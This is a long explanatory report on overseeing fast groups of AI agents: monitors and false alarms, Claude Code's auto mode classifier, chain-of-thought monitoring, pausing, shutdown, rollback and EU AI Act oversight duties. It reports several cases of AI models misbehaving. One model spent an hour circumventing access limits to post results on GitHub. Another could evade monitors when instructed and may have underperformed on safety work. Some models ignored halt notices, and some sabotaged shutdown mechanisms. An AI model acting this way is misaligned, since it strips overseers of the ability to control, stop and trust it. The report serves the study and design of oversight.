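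A full record also contains private information, such as bank details and employees' messages. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format for traces to include rules on what companies log, who may see it and how long they keep it. To stop agents leaking data to one another, Reid and colleagues describe a system in which agents work with placeholders such as "account A", and a trusted program inserts the real number at the end. This could also protect the log. Deleting records early protects privacy too, but it destroys evidence. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the first notes on the message board would have been gone before anyone connected the agents to Hugging Face.

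An organisation's records also usually cover only its own systems. If a supplier replies through its own sales agent, the purchasing company has that agent's messages but not the instructions the agent was given. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in a similar position in July, when each had evidence the other needed. A shared format would make two companies' records easier to combine, but the companies would still have to agree to exchange them.

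### From fixed rules to a person

Since nobody will read all of this, software has to select what people see. Most designs start with the checks that need the least computation. At the purchasing company, a fixed rule might first refuse any order to a supplier missing from the certifier's register. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they stop only what somebody thought to prohibit. Next comes a fast classifier, a model that answers yes or no without writing out any reasoning. If it flags the order, a slower model reads the trace and considers the context. A person sees the order only if the slower model flags it as well.

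This saves a lot of computing because few actions reach the stages that need the most of it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used the same approach for its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for policy violations. Running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what it flagged cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. The drawback is that anything the light check misses never reaches the thorough one.

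### Why most alerts are false

When harm is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of the purchasing agents' actions is harmful, which makes about 29 in ten days. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 2,900 alerts, of which 26 are real. As in the formula for approval rates, let h be the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

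R = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

Here R = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%.

The alerts arrive at about 12 an hour. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 36 minutes of every hour, so one person on duty could handle them. But that person would see a real alert only about every nine hours, after more than a hundred false ones, and could easily start to dismiss them by habit. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

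A second monitor can check the first one's alerts. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 52 alerts remain, 23 of them real. But the two monitors together miss five or six harmful actions, compared with three for the first monitor alone.

The gain depends heavily on the monitors' errors being independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the earlier formula for two agents gives the second monitor about an 11% chance of repeating one of the first's false alarms, compared with 1% if the errors are independent.

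| Arrangement | Alerts in ten days | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2,900 | 26 | 0.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 52 | 23 | 45% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.1 | 340 | 24 | 7% |
| Two that always agree | 2,900 | 26 | 0.9% |

Two monitors probably belong in the lower half of the table if they run on the same model or both rely on the same false note in the supplier file. The company might do better with a different kind of second check, such as searching the certifier's register.

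### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, an automated check that has begun to replace approval prompts in Claude Code, works in stages, and Anthropic has published its error rates. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it lets some actions through without any check by a model, including reading files and editing files inside the project, where a developer can see and reverse the changes. Everything else, such as shell commands and requests to websites, goes to a classifier.

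The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to accept a bad action. It does not see the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions, so it sometimes can't determine whether the agent found a detail in a reliable source or made it up.

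When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. Auto mode therefore involves a person only when the classifier repeatedly blocks an agent.

Auto mode also checks a task when the orchestrator delegates it to a sub-agent, and can refuse it. The sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user, so a classifier that looked only at the sub-agent would treat the task as authorised. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

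### What did Anthropic measure?

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| What Anthropic tested | Error | First verdict alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

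The second step removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through, as in the calculation for two monitors. A monitor with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would give the purchasing company about 1,200 alerts in ten days, of which 24 would be real.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a purchasing manager who writes "get the gloves sorted by Friday" has not agreed to an uncertified supplier, but a classifier might count her message as consent. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who carefully check every action.

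In its August 2026 comparison of auto mode with paid testers, Anthropic found that auto mode caught 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Auto mode's rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that it allowed.

The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. Having both check every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers might catch more, but the test gives no reason to think that a human reviewer would catch most of what the software misses. Anthropic also did not publish a false-alarm rate for this test, so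 the catch rate is hard to judge.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. People who keep manual approval may do riskier work, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

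Two outside companies ran other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which outside content contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of these attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

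### Reading the agent's reasoning

Auto mode ignores the agent's reasoning, but other monitors read it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in every workload where a model has tools, including training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

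In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and extended monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, also said the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done on a range of tasks, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra was generally harder to judge than Sol from its reasoning alone and from its reasoning and actions together. It was easier to judge from its actions alone, although OpenAI attributes part of that to flaws in the tests.

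The main cause is that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, sometimes empty ones, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra reasons at length, most of the gap closes. Suppose a purchasing agent pays a supplier whose certificate has expired, and writes no reasoning. A monitor can still flag the payment, but it can't tell whether the agent misread the date or knew the certificate had expired. OpenAI similarly expects many highly destructive acts to be detectable from actions alone, but says subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake.

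OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. This is evidence of what Astra can do when instructed, not of how it usually behaves. In most of OpenAI's other tests, Astra kept to its limits better than Sol. Still, OpenAI warns that if future models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. It is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it works.

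Researchers had expected something like this. A 2025 paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers according to Gizmodo, called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Reid and colleagues explain that models reason in readable language because they learned from human writing, and that further training for performance could make their reasoning more efficient but less readable. They advise developers not to reward agents for pleasing a monitor, since this could teach the agents to hide what the monitor looks for.

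No company can protect readable reasoning across the industry by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers of a model repeatedly. They worried mainly about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is fairly confident that design changes are not why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

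### Watching sequences of actions

A series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. The company told it to post its results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour getting around them and then posted its results on GitHub.

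OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the sequence suggests the model is bypassing one of the user's limits, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and trained it to remember them better.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives no rates. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if the command had not timed out. The replays came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch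 new ones.

A monitor of this kind follows one agent's session. In the glove case, 30 agents read the same false note and each placed ordinary-looking orders, so 30 separate monitors might find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a monitor would have to follow the supplier file and the messages across the whole group, which requires a joint record.

### Google DeepMind's plan

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for the agents that work inside the company. The plan treats each agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee who has access to the building and may be dishonest. Other AI systems, which the company trusts more, review the agents' reasoning and actions. They can review reversible, low-risk actions afterwards, but the plan calls for a monitor that blocks the most dangerous actions before they take effect. The requirements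 become stricter as models get better at causing harm and at hiding their reasoning. Kahn (2026) reports that Google published the plan partly to help other AI laboratories.

The company has tried an early version on a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood a request or been too eager to complete it, rather than from hostile intent. The purchasing company's monitor should therefore look for ordinary overreach as well as sabotage.

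Shah and Flynn name three measures of success: coverage (the share of activity that is monitored), recall (the share of misconduct in that activity that the monitor catches), and response time. If harmful actions are spread evenly across the agents' work, a monitor that covers 80% of the work with 90% recall catches 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9). None of the three measures includes false alarms, which make up 99% of the reviewer's work in the purchasing example. A company that tracked only these measures could improve its figures by flagging more actions, and leave its staff with more alerts than they can handle.

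### Who checks the monitor?

When agents act too fast for a supervisor to review everything, a monitor can still alert her to some of their actions. For the rest, she depends on its miss rate, which is much harder to measure than its false alarm rate. She can count false alarms by reading the alerts, but to find misses, someone has to search the 285,000 actions that the monitor let through, about three of which are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. This is probably why Anthropic had 10,000 actions for measuring false alarms but only 52 real cases for measuring misses.

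Planted errors give a better estimate, as they do for human reviewers. Someone other than the monitor's builders should choose which errors to plant, because the builders are likely to test for what they already had in mind. Apollo's second set of attacks is a good example, because Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to fit those attacks.

Having an AI model do the checking brings back the problem of shared errors. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make the same mistakes as the systems they judge, or agree with them too readily. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge Astra, and Anthropic used a Claude model to check Claude. A model might also do poor work on purpose when it helps with safety research. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like, though this is one researcher's suspicion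 and hasn't been established. However, Apollo's tests for OpenAI found that Astra falsified data at a much lower rate than Sol in one simulated research task, though Apollo cautioned that Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

With a monitor, people no longer have to judge an order every three seconds, which nobody can do. An engineer can instead spend a week testing the software that judges the orders. Such testing can restore a good deal of the company's control over faults that it can describe and plant deliberately, such as expired certificates. It helps much less with faults that nobody has imagined or that look like honest mistakes.

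The testing also has to continue because a monitor that works well with one model can work less well with the next, even if nobody changes the monitor, as Astra's shorter reasoning shows. If the purchasing company gives its agents a new model and the catch rate for planted certificates falls from 90% to 70%, a named person should be responsible for detecting the drop and deciding whether the agents may keep buying.

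## Where can fast agents be stopped in time?

A monitor's alert is only useful if there is still time to prevent the harm. It takes time to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agents, and the total has to be shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible:

T_detect + T_decide + T_stop < T_harm.

Suppose all of the purchasing group's 20 consequential actions a minute are purchases, and the agents start relying on a false certificate. A monitor detects this after 20 minutes, the supervisor takes another eight minutes to decide to stop the agents, and stopping them and their payments takes two more minutes. By then, 600 purchases have gone through. The company can still block all the payments if they leave the bank an hour after each purchase, but if they leave after ten minutes, the money for the first 400 is already gone.

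The company could instead have software pause the group once 100 purchases are waiting for review. The group reaches that limit in five minutes and then buys nothing more, whether the supervisor responds in half an hour or the next morning. If the group makes r purchases a minute, the supervisor takes T minutes to respond and the limit is N, the number of purchases made before the response is the smaller of rT and N.

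The group can then buy only as fast as people review, so with four reviewers it would make 80 purchases an hour instead of 1,200. The company could instead let a reviewer release each batch of 100 after checking five purchases at random. If 31 of the 100 came from an uncertified supplier, she would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, her chance of finding it would be 5%. The hold limits the number of purchases but not their size, so the company also needs a limit on their total value.

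### Where to intervene

An automatic hold is one of several ways to intervene. The table lists them in the order they can take effect, from before an action to after it.

| Intervention point | Trigger | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent tries something outside its job | Staff have to grant exceptions for unusual work | The agent gets another agent to do it |
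| Approval of irreversible steps | An agent requests such a step | Work waits for a person | The reviewer approves by habit, or a related action goes ahead anyway |
| Staged actions | An agent takes an action of a chosen type, which takes effect only after a delay | Good actions are late too | Nobody looks during the delay |
| Limits on rate and number of agents | A count or total reaches its maximum | Work slows at busy times | The harm stays below the limit |
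| Automatic pause | A measured pattern crosses a threshold | False alarms leave the group idle | The harm does not affect what the software measures |
| Shutdown | A person or program orders it | Unfinished work is lost | Sub-agents keep running |
| Rollback | Somebody finds a fault in finished work | Good work may be undone as well | Effects outside the company remain |

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at every handoff, so that a sub-agent receives only what its task requires. For example, an agent that only compares offers needs to read the supplier file but not change it. Reid and colleagues also warn of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent without permission to approve a supplier asks an agent with that permission to do it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Software should therefore check authority at each sensitive action, not just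 when the job starts. Otherwise, an agent that passed the check at 9:00 could continue after a supervisor withdrew its permission at 10:00.

Staging lengthens T_harm, which gives a slow reviewer a chance to stop the action. However, a certificate that was valid when the agent placed the order may expire before the order takes effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a check goes stale unless it is tied to the version of the record it examined. The software should therefore repeat the check when the delay ends.

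Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on how many sub-agents can run at once and how often they can call outside services. Without a cap, an orchestrator might start 40 more agents to clear a backlog, which would double the damage done before people can respond.

### Does a pause hold everything?

Approval prompts can fail even when the reviewer makes the right decision. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. Five of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can pause an action to ask for approval. In all five, other actions in the same step could go ahead during that pause.

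A purchasing agent might request a payment to a new supplier and, in the same step, email the supplier to start production. The software holds the payment for a supervisor's approval but sends the email. Two minutes later the supervisor refuses the payment, but the supplier has already started production. A faster supervisor wouldn't help, because the email goes out before she can answer. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran alongside the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of those scheduled for later did.

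Khan then ran real language models on unmodified software, using tasks designed so that actions could slip through, and some did in 215 of 1,200 runs. In a more natural customer-service test, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault could not appear. In every framework, some actions also took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that every outside action must pass through. In tests, it blocked all the faults and added about a millisecond to each change. That delay is tiny compared with the minutes a person needs, so an enforced pause need not make agents noticeably slower. These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who also built the program, and the program works only if agents cannot bypass it.

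### Shutting down a group

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with agents checking a server's health. After an agent's first or second command, a notice told it to halt. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, kept working after the notice in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, and although they always acknowledged it when it appeared in the conversation, they still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs.

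Munirathinam also tested software that ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared. It stopped the agent in all 120 runs, across six models, compared with only 23% of runs on the same task when the model could choose whether to stop. Newer models may obey more often than these old ones, but a company doesn't need to rely on that. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that people can instead cut off the software that carries out the model's requests, by revoking its password or closing its account.

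Stopping an orchestrator this way may leave its sub-agents running. At the purchasing company, 40 sub-agents would continue to take a total of 20 actions a minute. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every sub-agent, and that agents run only for a limited time in case the signal never arrives. If each purchasing agent needed a new permit every 15 minutes, and the permits expired at staggered times, the sub-agents would take about 150 more actions before the last one stopped.

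A stop command also needs proof of who sent it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Undoing what agents have done

Rollback works best on things the company controls. It can restore yesterday's supplier file from a copy, but that does not cancel an order or get a payment back. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes internal states, which software can reconstruct, from external effects, which need a compensating action. For an order, the company might cancel it or return the goods, but either works only if the supplier agrees.

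Rollback can also cause new errors. Suppose agent 17 places an order at 10:00 and the company then restores the agent to its 9:58 state. The agent has no record of the order, so it may order again. A similar problem occurs when the connection fails before the supplier confirms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that blindly retrying creates a duplicate, and that the agent should first find out what the supplier received. It also notes that a restored agent can conflict with its peers, which may have acted on work that the rollback erased.

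*AgentRewind* (2026) restores a single agent's context and working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use on the next one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found rollback in only 27 and no measurements of how well recovery worked. It also found no method for rolling back memory distributed among several agents. A company that relies on rollback for a whole group would have to measure for itself how often rollback succeeds and how quickly.

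### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Since a person can't approve everything, the company has to decide which intervention point suits which action.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | A small order that the supplier will cancel for free. Let it go ahead, check a sample later and limit the total. | An enquiry that tells a supplier what the company needs. Use narrow permissions and a rate limit. |
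| **High stakes** | A change to a supplier's status in the shared file. Delay it before other agents can use it, and pause the group if many of them switch supplier. | A large payment to a new supplier. Require a person's approval. |

An action's stakes depend on how other agents respond to it. Changing "expired" to "approved" alters one word, but thirty agents may act on it. An action can also become harder to reverse over time, as an order does once the supplier dispatches it. Agents shouldn't categorize their own actions, since an agent that misjudges an action may misjudge its category too.

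Many small reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible one, partly because undoing them takes time. If each cancellation takes three minutes, four employees can cancel 80 orders an hour, so they would need seven and a half hours to cancel the 600 purchases in the earlier example. If suppliers accept cancellations for only two hours after an order, the employees can cancel at most 160 of the 600, even though they could have cancelled any one of them.

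In other cases, the harm comes from many actions combined. The agents might gradually move small orders from the company's current glove maker to a new one, until the first closes its production line. The company can cancel its latest order, but it cannot get its former supplier back. Similarly, a series of individually harmless enquiries might together reveal the highest price the company is willing to pay.

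The company therefore needs limits on totals across the group, such as the share of spending that goes to one supplier in a month. It can also watch for sequences of actions heading towards a violation. Perez cites a 2026 study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. For a purchasing agent that takes one consequential action every two minutes, that would give about seven minutes' warning. This is enough time for software to pause the agent, but not for a supervisor who takes half an hour to respond.

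### What happened in automated trading

Financial markets have used automatic pauses for decades, and regulators have investigated their failures in detail. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September.

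One firm's program was selling E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010), it planned to sell 75,000 contracts and sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion, as prices fell rapidly up to 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade. When trading resumed, prices stabilised.

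CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in crediting the pause, but preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) also show the rebound starting then. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program behind the crash continued after the pause, until 2:51, even as prices rose. A second shortage of buyers had begun at about 2:45 in individual shares, where trading had not paused.

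Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop where it needed one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server activated an old function that no longer detected when it had filled an order. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

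Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account. Their screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and no software stopped orders once the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so only an automatic limit could have stopped them in time.

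Knight's staff also made things worse when they tried to roll back the update. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide employees in such an incident.

### How market pauses work

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for single stocks. The first version stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, 2010). Exchanges later replaced this with price bands that block trades too far from a stock's recent average price, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of its band. A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% limit stopped trading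 four times in March 2020.

Pauses give traders time to check their information but can have side effects. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and studies of real markets disagree about how strong it is. China introduced a market-wide pause in January 2016, then suspended it after it closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Pausing one part of a market can also disrupt another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual securities more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the paused shares.

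The magnet effect is a reason for the purchasing company not to show agents how close the group is to its limit, because the agents might rush their remaining orders. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI agents.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

An exchange's computers handle all of its trades, so they can stop every participant at once. AI agents often act through several companies' services, and Perez warns that stopping them at one point may not stop their activity elsewhere. If the purchasing company blocked the agents from its bank account, for example, they could still send emails that commit it to buying gloves.

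Exchanges can also monitor prices, which are public, change quickly and are closely related to the harm, because a crash is itself a fall in price. When purchasing agents buy uncertified gloves, the price may look excellent. The company can pause purchases when spending is unusual, but to catch unsafe ones it first has to find a measure that changes when safety gets worse.

A market pause also helps because other traders can return with new orders, some within seconds. Nobody arrives to check the certificate if software pauses the purchasing agents for five seconds, so their pause has to last until a person or an independent check has resolved the problem. Their mistakes are also harder to undo. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the flash crash, but a company has no such authority over its suppliers.

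Finally, AI agents sometimes work around an obstacle, whereas Knight's software didn't look for another way to trade. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. These experiments were artificial and don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but they are a good reason to deny agents access to the pause controls.

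### When stopping causes harm

A sudden stop can be dangerous. In Perez's example, cutting the power to a chemical plant may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Stopping one train affects those behind it, and pressing an escalator's emergency button needlessly can injure riders. If the purchasing agents supplied a hospital, shutting them down abruptly might leave it without gloves, or leave a supplier paid for an order that nobody had placed.

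Stopping too early can also waste work. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents doing computer tasks corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without help, typically in two steps. This is a good reason not to pause for every mistake, but it doesn't justify waiting when an action is irreversible. An agent that notices two steps later that it has paid the wrong supplier may be unable to recover the money.

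Chemical plants deal with the danger by defining a safe state in advance and shutting down in a planned order. Many are built so that a loss of power moves them towards that state. The purchasing company could first block new payments and orders, then let confirmed deliveries continue while staff settle any half-finished transactions, and finally shut down the agents. It would also need to cancel scheduled tasks and follow up on instructions the agents had already sent. An orderly shutdown takes longer, but if the irreversible actions stop first, the rest can take an hour without breaking the timing condition.

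The safety system needs protection too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered the malware only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit its own spending limit poses a similar problem, even if it isn't hostile.

The opposite danger is that people don't use a stop they have. Perez found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, as classified by two language models. This is weak evidence about agents in particular because the incidents also include deepfakes and fraud. People also hesitate to stop simple machines. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign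 to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

The purchasing company could similarly hold regular drills in which an employee shuts the group down without asking a manager first. It should time each drill until the last sub-agent stops and the last payment is blocked, because otherwise T_stop is only a guess.

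## What do laws and standards require of human oversight?

The purchasing company would hold its shutdown drills voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act will require a way to stop the system, logs, and competent supervisors, but only for systems classified as high-risk and not before December 2027.

### Which systems count as high-risk?

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an AI system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do. Under this approach, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk if it also judges creditworthiness.

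One such agent might bring the whole group under the rules. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, reports that draft guidance from the European Commission treats AI systems linked in a single use as one high-risk system. If the purchasing company added an agent that checked the credit of self-employed suppliers, the rules could cover all its purchasing agents. It is often unclear whether the rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not firmly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

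The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in June 2026, postponed these rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the areas listed in the annex and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Nobody has yet had to comply with the articles described below.

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. If the purchasing company built its own group of agents on a model bought from another company, it would probably be both.

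### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14, the main rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The table compares the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* with a hypothetical case in which the purchasing system is high-risk and the company's only oversight is a named reviewer with an approve button.

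| Clause | Requirement | Would the reviewer and her button meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively, with suitable interface tools | No. At three minutes each, she can examine 20 of the 1,200 actions an hour |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | No, if uncertified gloves look like any other order. Overspending is outside this clause |
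| 14(3) | Oversight matches the system's risks, autonomy and context | Probably not, since every order gets the same button whatever is at stake |
| 14(4)(a) | She can understand the system's limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | No. She sees single orders but not the supplier file or the agents' messages |
| 14(4)(b) | She can stay aware of automation bias | Possibly, with training or a warning on her screen |
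| 14(4)(c) | She can interpret the output correctly | No, if "approved" has stopped meaning that somebody read the certificate |
| 14(4)(d) | She can disregard, override or reverse the output | Only for orders that wait for her or that the supplier will cancel |
| 14(4)(e) | She can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar, and it halts safely | No. Refusing one order leaves 40 agents running |

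These answers are a reading of the text, which no regulator has yet enforced. The duties in 14(4) also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue about how far they apply. Nannini and colleagues infer that whether the Act requires a person to approve an action beforehand depends on how much risk remains after other safeguards. The company may therefore not need an approve button for many orders, though the button alone would not satisfy Article 14 anyway. It could remove the button for cheap, reversible orders and still comply if its supervisors could monitor the group, reverse its orders and stop it.

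The clause on automation bias is the easiest to satisfy and may achieve the least, because a reviewer can know all about the bias and still approve everything. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of agents per person. But for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A similar rule for the purchasing group's 1,200 actions an hour would require 120 reviewers.

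### Logs and the deployer's duties

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). A list of the reviewer's approvals would not be enough, because it would not show that an agent had changed a certificate from "expired" to "approved". The article does not specifically mention messages between agents, so companies may disagree about how many to keep.

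Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers. The main ones, as summarized in the European Commission's *Article 26*, are to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months. Logs kept for six months would have covered the ten weeks of the Hugging Face case. But Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows that deployers must keep only the logs under their control, which do not include the logs of a supplier's sales agent.

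Companies need more than a reviewer's name on an organisation chart to prove that someone is overseeing an AI system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says they need to show what the reviewer may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom the reviewer alerts, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The Act requires providers to design oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but Gardhouse and colleagues think it does not clearly oblige deployers to put those measures into practice. This is debatable, since deployers must follow the instructions for use, and a provider can write the measures into them. If the instructions require a second reviewer above 50 cases an hour, a company that exceeds that rate with only one reviewer would seem to be in breach. Their concern is more serious when the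 instructions are vague.

### Could some agents be impossible to oversee lawfully?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 relies on two assumptions that often fail for agents: that people can understand a system's behaviour as it happens, and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Someone must specify in advance what triggers an automatic emergency stop, which is difficult when agents work in new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. The company that builds an agent also needs detailed information about the underlying model, but the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough of it.

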